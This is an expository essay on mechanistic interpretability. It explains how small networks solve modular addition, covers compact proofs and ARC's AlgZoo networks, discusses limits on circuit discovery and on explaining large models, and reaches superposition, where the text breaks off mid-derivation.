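This value reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The final score for c is a weighted sum of these values over the frequencies the network uses.

With modulus 7 one can do all of this on paper. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1 each step is 51.4 degrees, so 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, while 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.87 + 0.09, or 0.97 after rounding, and these are the cosine and sine of 2. Repeating the calculation at frequencies 2 and 3 and adding the results with equal weights gives the following scores:

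| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by a margin of only 0.38. With all three frequencies the margin is 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Combining frequencies matters even more in the larger network. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie.

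The identities require multiplying a cosine of a by a cosine of b. A neuron cannot directly multiply two of its inputs, but an attention head can form such products because it multiplies the information it moves by a proportion that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads do this, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly amplify the token vectors. The neurons therefore have to produce the products for the remaining frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how they do so when each neuron only adds its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero.

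### The evidence in the weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the token vectors. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They then examined the combined matrix that maps the neurons to the scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error under 0.55 per cent of its size.

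If the algorithm is right, the neurons' activations along those ten directions should match the cosine and sine of w(a+b). They did, with a single cosine or sine explaining between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance along each direction. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosine terms explained 95 per cent of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million scores the network produces across all inputs.

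These findings are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network depends on the structure. The intact network's loss on unseen pairs was 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73). Relative to the intact network, keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, removing all other frequencies from the scores lowered it by 70 per cent, and replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised it by 3 per cent without changing the accuracy.

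An ablation that improves a network indicates that the parts left out of the algorithm are not useful, but also that the algorithm describes a cleaner network than the one training produced. This difference matters little for predicting answers, since both losses are tiny, but more for the abstract's claim that the algorithm was fully reverse-engineered, because 79 neurons did not meet the 85 per cent standard.

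Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same general method with three or four key frequencies each, though not the same ones. To track how the method developed during training, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss using only the key frequencies, and separately with those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, performance on unseen pairs barely changed, but these measures showed the network gradually building the method. Performance on those pairs jumped suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Calculating them requires knowing the finished network's key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come.

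### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether other networks would learn it too. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed so that its heads could not multiply. Both networks solved the task and arranged their token vectors in circles, but the one with fixed attention appeared to use a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza.

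The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. With modulus 7, the pairs that add up to 2 are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, two on each side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The side doesn't matter, and taking absolute values discards it. Neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

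The weakness of this method is that some midpoints lie close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, but the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 from it. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues tested this on the network with fixed attention by keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three, and all of them with six. The additional circles work best for the pairs on which the original ones work poorly. The standard transformer got every pair right with only three circles.

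Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set at levels between fixed and fully trainable. As the level rose, the networks switched rather sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher level. Most of the networks fitted neither algorithm. Of the one-layer networks that solved the task, only 34 per cent had token vectors that met a strict test for circles. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent did. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular solutions for future work.

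### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clock and pizza are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set, and only 14 is in both sets. The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, which a prime such as 59 lacks, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with approximate sets.

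In the modulus-7 table, the scores at frequency 1 are positive for candidates 1, 2 and 3, those at frequency 2 for 2, 5 and 6, and those at frequency 3 for 0, 2 and 4. Only candidate 2 has a positive score at all three frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The numbers of frequencies they found in trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs closely fitted a logarithmic curve.

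Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the neurons, before the cut-off at zero. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance for the frequency they examined, and the points filled a disc, as expected of a pizza, whereas a clock would have put them on the rim of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity between the two designs. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together produced a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of that surface.

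These measurements and those of Nanda and colleagues can both be right. Nanda and colleagues fitted their polynomials to the neurons' outputs, after the cut-off, while the McGill group looked at the inputs. Cutting off a sum of two waves at zero creates products of those waves, which would also explain where the products in the original account come from. Chun Hei Yip and three co-authors had already offered an account of this step in their 2024 paper *Modular addition without black-boxes*, whose subtitle describes the MLP as computing numerical integration.

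It is not yet known whether attention heads do any of the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used modulus 59 throughout, so their tests do not settle the question for the modulus-113 network. Zhong's measures also separated the two published networks clearly. One measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network's scores depend less on the difference between a and b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail is counted as part of an algorithm.

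The circles and waves are less controversial. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same few-frequency structure in recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces these waves from random weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies compete and some win out. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across modular-addition studies. That seems fair for the designs those studies chose, but Zhong and colleagues found many non-circular networks, which is a reason not to treat the arrangement as universal.

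### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The shuffles of a hand of cards are another, since one shuffle followed by a second is itself a shuffle. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the modular-addition account to groups in general, proposing that networks trained on other groups also turn their inputs into such matrices and multiply them.

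Dashiell Stander and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations (shuffles) under identical conditions and found that the networks relied on cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a group can be divided.

Three cards can be shuffled in six ways, which form three sets of two according to where the top card goes. Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to the middle and the second moves the middle card to the bottom. The combined shuffle then moves the top card to the bottom, and only two of the six shuffles do that. Knowing where one more card ends up identifies which of the two it is, so a network could find the combined shuffle by narrowing down sets, without multiplying matrices.

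The same example shows how careful people could misread a tiny network. The usual matrix for a shuffle of three cards has a 1 in the bottom-left corner if the top card moves to the bottom, and a 0 otherwise. That number is both a matrix entry and a record of membership in a coset, so neurons that track it fit both explanations equally well. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to work out how the network combines such numbers.

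McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and propose a higher-level reconciliation. Because their approximate sets generalise cosets, they suggest that networks trained on modular addition and on shuffles both narrow down sets, and they conjecture that this holds for all groups. They studied only modular addition, took the result for shuffles from Stander and colleagues, and acknowledge that the groups in between are untested. Meanwhile, Wilson Wu and colleagues had returned to these networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). "Verified" refers to a way of testing explanations that does not depend on how convincing they look.

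### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation of a network by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy without weakening the guarantee much. Anyone can prove a small network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, which requires no understanding of the network but makes the proof very long. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the cases and still guarantee a certain accuracy.

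Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 networks they had trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, vectors of 32 numbers, no neurons and 8,320 parameters in total. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks were right on average 99.92 per cent of the time.

The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are far smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention score that depends on position left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

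Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this knowledge into 102 proof strategies. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check it. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
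| Also use how attention grows with size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cheaper estimate of the attention scores | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that the head averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the mixed inputs built from them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proof in the third row is another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee drops by 25 points.

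The guarantee drops because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. It in effect gives those parts the values that would harm the network's performance most, whereas an ablation sets them to zero or an average, so an approximation that looks excellent in an ablation can give a poor guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that fitted the simplified picture of attention more closely tended to give better guarantees, which is some evidence that the method measures faithfulness. The method also penalises explanations that treat every case separately, because a proof based on such an explanation would be no shorter than running the network on every input.

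Small unexplained errors are a more serious obstacle. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several smaller matrices, each close to a simple form. When Gross and colleagues simplified each one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly don't combine this way, but nobody has a short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, worst-case proofs will get harder with every added layer, even where the main mechanism is well understood. They suggest that guarantees about typical errors, rather than the worst ones, might avoid this problem.

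*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. It lists the work of Wu and colleagues and a 2025 study led by Louis Jaburi as examples of the method's use. Researchers still need other methods to find the explanations. Gross and colleagues say their own proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

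### Why these networks were easier to explain

In all of these cases the researchers could write the correct answer for any input as a short formula. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the trigonometric identities because those identities solve the problem. A language model's training data contains no such formula for the next word.

The tasks also have an exact mathematical structure, which helps researchers know where to look. Waves around a circle are a natural way to describe addition modulo a number, which is why the Fourier transform reduced thousands of weights to five frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, since not all of them have a known algorithm of this kind, so it used summary statistics such as how few frequencies dominate the weights.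 The networks in that study are small too, but small size alone does not make a network explainable, and researchers still cannot explain some networks that are far smaller.

Researchers could list every possible input to these small networks. Nanda and colleagues could check all 12,769 pairs, and Gross and colleagues could compare each shortened proof with the true accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, so anyone testing an explanation of it has to rely on a sample.

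## What size changes and what it does not

A network with fewer parameters is not necessarily easier to explain. Researchers can describe most of what the modular-addition network does in a page or two, although it has 226,688 parameters. But they have not fully explained a network with only 432 parameters, about 500 times fewer, even though they know exactly what task it performs.

### A network with 432 parameters

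This network comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, released in early 2026. The networks in it have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks that large language models can easily do. ARC has spent most of its time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time. If h stands for the activations of the hidden neurons so far and x for the next number, each step computes

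new h = max(0, W h + v x)

with the cut-off applied to each neuron separately. After the last number, a further set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score wins. With d neurons and lists of n numbers, this takes d² + d + nd parameters.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and 10 parameters. It takes two numbers as input and only has to find the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. When this version is given 3 and then 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step. In the second step they compute max(0, −3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and max(0, 3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The first neuron now holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first. If the first number were larger, the second neuron would hold the difference instead. The first position scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the second scores 0 − 2 = −2, so the network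 correctly picks the 3.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are slightly out of balance, so it can make mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC calculated from the weights alone that it should make a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its structure instead of from examples. It judges such estimates in two ways. The first is whether running the network on random inputs would give a better estimate for the same amount of computing. The second is the total surprise of the facts the explanation relies on, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. The explanation of the 10-parameter network relies on 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of weights and 4 comparisons, which count for one bit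 each, and 2 near-equalities that hold to one part in 2,048, which count for 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights, and thinks it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
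| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

In the largest of these networks, ARC could say what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Three of them hold the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, and two of these three also subtract the latest number from the result. The other two hold differences between the overall maximum and another value. Leaving out a number is useful because, when that number is the maximum, the largest one remaining is the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to roles like these. It also had no way to track the small errors its approximations introduced, so it could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to improve on here, since 10,000 random lists are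 enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC's standard is stricter than the one researchers applied to modular addition, so the two cases are hard to compare directly. But the 432-parameter network is also less well explained by a looser standard. Nanda and colleagues fitted simple formulas to 85 per cent of the neurons in their network, whereas ARC could describe 31 per cent of the neurons in its own.

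ARC also used the leave-one-out idea to build a network by hand that gets 99 per cent of lists right. People can follow how this network works, but it needs 22 neurons, or 726 parameters in this design, which makes it larger than the network they cannot follow. Shrinking a network can make it harder to explain because a small network has less room to keep separate jobs in separate places.

Biologists have met a similar problem in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which usually has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, traced from electron-microscope images. Neuroscientists can explain some of the worm's behaviour, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, but they still cannot fully predict what it will do. The worm is weaker evidence than AlgZoo, though, because ARC has all the weights,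 while biologists have only something like the architecture. Their map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one acts on another or whether it excites or inhibits it, and it omits chemical signals that pass between neurons with no direct connection.

### Reading every parameter

A larger network takes longer to read and may need a longer complete description. Its parts can also interact in more ways, and the important ones are harder to find. These four problems have different remedies.

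Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 31,700 years, the same time it would take to compute a single token by hand. A million people could share the reading and finish in under twelve days, but each would have read only a millionth of the network.

At the same speed, reading the modular-addition network takes 63 hours and reading the 432-parameter network takes just over seven minutes. Anyone can read the smaller one and still not know how it works. Nanda and colleagues explained the larger one by using the Fourier transform to summarise its weights, rather than going through them one by one. Being short enough to read is therefore not sufficient for an explanation, and it is not necessary if someone finds the right summary.

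### How long a complete account would be

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how long an account would have to be if, unlike a summary, it left out nothing that the network had learned. Morris and colleagues trained language models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. A token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities carries 10 bits of information. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model must be storing the other 9. The researchers added up the stored bits and enlarged the data set until the total stopped rising.

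The amount the models could store stopped increasing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for models with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the number of bits in each parameter hardly increased storage.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge that a model has seen many times in training. It also finds that models lose little capacity when they use only a small part of the network for each token. A model with 32 alternative sub-networks used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, and its capacity fell by a factor of 1.3. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they know, combines the two measurements into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

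For a model with a trillion parameters, these figures give the following:

| Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|
| 2 (facts) | 250 gigabytes |
| 3.6 (random sequences) | 450 gigabytes |
| 16 (a typical file of weights) | 2,000 gigabytes |

If each character carried a full eight bits of information, with none of the redundancy of ordinary prose, 450 gigabytes would fill 900,000 books of half a million characters each. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even the lowest figure, 250 gigabytes, is more than 140 times that.

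Morris and colleagues made their detailed capacity measurements on models with about 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, so the estimate for a trillion parameters extrapolates by a factor of more than 100,000. It also assumes that training has filled the model to capacity and that the model's contents are as patternless as random sequences. Real text has patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on it memorise until they are full, then begin to replace memorised details with general regularities, which can be much shorter to state than the cases they cover.

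The estimate should be higher because a model's exact outputs also depend on its random starting weights, which contain no information about the training data. An account that predicted every output exactly would have to include their effects too. The file of weights sets an upper limit on the estimate, since it is a complete account, though nobody can use it as an explanation.

The modular-addition network shows how far a network's capacity can exceed what it learns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 816,000 bits. A table of the answers to all 12,769 possible sums needs only about 87,000, so the network could have memorised the whole table nine times over. Instead, it learned a rule that a person can write down in a few lines, plus some unexplained remainder. Capacity therefore gives only an upper bound on how long an account of a network has to be.

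### Interactions between parts

A list of parts does not explain a network if the effect of each part depends on the others. In the AlgZoo networks, this dependence comes from the cut-off at zero. For any fixed pattern of which neurons are above zero at each step, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, but the number of possible patterns grows rapidly with the number of neurons and steps. Two neurons over two steps allow at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns, four neurons over three steps at most 2¹² = 4,096, and sixteen neurons over ten steps at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸.

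Most of these patterns never occur, but the growth in their number explains ARC's difficulty. ARC could explain the 10-parameter network by checking the six regions of inputs on which the network behaves like a single sum. In the 32-parameter network, it had to use approximate symmetries to avoid checking too many cases. In the 432-parameter network, it could no longer check the cases one by one. Doing so would not have produced an explanation anyway because, as ARC points out, a list of the cases in a much deeper network would contain far more bits than the weights.

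The modular-addition network has 512 neurons, so even more patterns are possible at a single token. It was easier to explain because most of its neurons each follow waves of a single frequency, so a researcher can treat them as a few groups. The difficulty of explaining a network depends on how many interactions someone has to follow separately, which can be far fewer than the number possible.

In one setting, a larger network is easier to predict. Another team at ARC, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), studied networks with random, untrained weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They tried to calculate the networks' average output without running any inputs through them. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small, weakly related contributions, so its values across many inputs nearly follow a bell curve, which a few statistics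 describe well. Their method carries these statistics from layer to layer and corrects for departures from the bell shape.

When the target error is small enough, the computation required grows with the square of the layer's width for sampling but only in proportion to the width for this method, so the method's advantage increases as networks get wider. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (327,680 weights), the method outperformed sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did particularly well on rare events, which sampling mostly misses.

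In this respect, the network is more like a gas than a machine. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas in a bottle because the individual molecules hardly matter. However, Wu and colleagues studied networks with random weights, and training creates the strong, specific relationships between neurons that their approximation treats as small. Their method also scales worse with depth than sampling does. Their result does not explain how any trained network works, but it shows that it is possible to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights even when it has hundreds of thousands of parameters.

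### The cost of searching

Even if a behaviour depends on only a few neurons, someone still has to find them. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked how much computation this takes. Their simplest problem is to decide whether an MLP contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

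The obvious method is to try every subset of neurons. With 16 neurons there are 65,536 subsets, which a laptop can test quickly. With 100 neurons there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding these circuits is intractable in the sense of being NP-hard, which means that no such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

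Adolfi and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. The problem is to decide whether a list of people and friendships contains k people who are all friends with one another. They build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network contains a working circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For three friends, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore also give a fast method for finding groups of friends, and nobody knows of one.

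Settling for a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions, including which neurons to ablate to break a behaviour or patch to produce it. Many of these are also intractable, and making the network shallower does not help by itself.

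These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the networks in the proofs were built to encode puzzles, and trained ones may be easier. Finding weights that fit a data set is also NP-hard in the worst case, even for tiny networks, yet companies train large networks every day with methods that aren't guaranteed to work quickly in every case. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody knows enough about real networks to assume anything more favourable. They also cite experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits. Those failures could be due to a hard search problem, but they could equally be due to poor methods or to behaviours that have no small circuit.

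The search can also be easy if, instead of the smallest circuit, the researcher accepts one that works and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. The researcher can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time from the full network until the behaviour stops. This must happen at some point, because the full network produces the behaviour and an empty one does not. The circuit just before the final removal works, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. The search takes no more tests than there are neurons. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, so it makes a poor explanation, but the researcher learns where an intervention will have an effect.

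The 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, so testing every subset of them takes little computation. Such a search can show which neurons matter but not what they compute, and ARC still could not explain how the network works.

### Can an explanation be short enough?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the obstacle is more basic than any of these difficulties. They describe large models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak nonlinear connections, and say such systems cannot easily be broken down into simple mechanisms. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

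A leading model's weights take up terabytes, they note, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. They suggest that if such a reduction were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

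They add that a shorter description loses the unusual cases first. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs for which no simple rule works, and those are often the inputs where it does something dangerous. An explanation that covers only the typical cases would be least useful where safety depends on it. They also cite a decade of interpretability methods that disappointed their inventors, and recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons.

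The comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks, because an explanation does not have to fit in one person's memory. No engineer keeps a whole airliner in mind, but engineers can look up any part and know how the parts fit together. A network can also be much larger than its solution requires. One line of code can replace the modular-addition network, as their argument predicts, yet training produced a far larger network. Hinton's remark applies better to tasks like recognising pedestrians, where programmers tried for decades to write the rules and failed.

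One reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that a complete account might consist of a short description of general mechanisms and a very long list of facts. Similarly, a person can learn to use a telephone directory from one sentence of instructions, without reading the directory. If a language model looks up the capital of France and the capital of Peru in the same way, one description of the lookup covers both, and the capitals go in the list. The storage measurements make this plausible by showing that models can devote a great deal of capacity to facts. But they come from models trained on artificial data, and they do not show how much of an ordinary model consists of separable facts, or whether its mechanisms are few enough to describe. Mechanisms are also more likely to interfere with one another on unusual inputs, and a list of facts would not cover that interference.

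Another reply is that machines could do the reading instead of people. The computer that runs a language model already reads every weight it uses for each token, so a machine can read a trillion numbers. An AI agent could search the weights, store an explanation hundreds of gigabytes long, and answer questions about it. ARC is working towards something similar, an algorithm that derives facts about a network from its weights. It calls this aim ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability", since no person would have to understand the result.

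Using an AI agent to explain a network helps with reading time and, to some extent, with length. It does not make the search for an explanation easier, because the theorems of Adolfi and colleagues apply to any method, whether people or machines carry it out. It also leaves people relying on an agent that may be as opaque as the network it describes. How serious that is depends on whether they can check its answers. A proposed circuit for a single input is easy to check, even if it was very hard to find, because anyone can run it and compare its output with the network's. Claims about every possible input are much harder to check, and they matter most for ruling out rare failures.

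Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept much of the comparison with weather and gases but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They call the central challenge "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since researchers can measure every weight, activation and training step. They argue that the complexity hides regularities, such as the laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data. A good theory, in their view, should give up detail to reveal these regularities, because a map that showed every detail of the world would be as big as the world. The theory they expect would describe training and overall statistics, and predict the average case accurately. It could be correct and complete on its own terms without explaining why a model gave a particular answer, so it does not address the worry about unusual cases.

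### What separates the explained networks from the others

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, as two networks with very similar tasks show. The network that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 parameters, 19 times as many as ARC's network for finding the second-largest of ten. Gross and colleagues still proved good guarantees about the larger network, because one regularity in its attention head covers millions of inputs. In the smaller network, ten steps feed into one another through neurons that do several things, and ARC has found no regularity that covers most of what they do.

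To predict how hard a network will be to explain, it is more useful to know how far its learned solution can be compressed, in terms that people or their tools can use, than to know its size. Size limits this compression only loosely, because a large network can repeat one short rule many times and a small network can have hardly any description shorter than itself.

Knowing the target function, meaning the rule for the right answer, can also help someone explain a network, as it did for Nanda and colleagues. It does not guarantee success, because the rule does not specify the network's method. ARC knows that its network should find the second-largest number in a list, but the network gets 4.7 per cent of lists wrong, and which ones cannot be predicted from the definition.

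Compressibility is harder to measure than size. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest possible description, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists, so the 432-parameter network may have a simple explanation that nobody has found.

Researchers cannot write down the target function of a whole language model, but they can for some narrow tasks, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the name of a person mentioned earlier. For these tasks, they know the right answer and can guess at methods for reaching it, however many parameters the model has.

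## Whether single neurons in large models can be read

Researchers who want to explain a whole language model usually start from its parts. Neurons are an obvious choice because each neuron's activation is a single, easily recorded number. If each neuron tracked one recognisable thing, researchers could label them all and then study how they affect one another. For several years, most of the field thought language models were too tangled for this. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that neurons in these models are much easier to read than the field had thought.

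### The cat-and-car neuron

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a network on many inputs and collect the ones that activate the neuron most. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Some neurons responded to simple things such as curves, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to several things that look unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the best-known example, which Olah's team described in 2020: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

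Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to explain. When a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a high activation could mean either, and the label "cat or car" gives little idea of how that activation affects later neurons. If the combination is arbitrary, knowing nine of the things that activate a neuron doesn't help predict the tenth.

The polysemanticity observed in neurons can have more than one cause, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several. For example, suppose two neurons store two features, x₁ and x₂, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic, but half the sum of the two activations is x₁ and half the difference is x₂. The network has as many neurons as features, but the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons.

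### Two features in one dimension

Most researchers came to favour another explanation, superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to analyse. Their main toy network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h, then tries to recover the original:

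h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. The loss is the sum of (x − x′)² over all the features, with each term multiplied by the feature's importance.

Take two equally important features and only one number h to store them in. With weights of 1 and −1 and constants of 0, the network computes

h = x₁ − x₂

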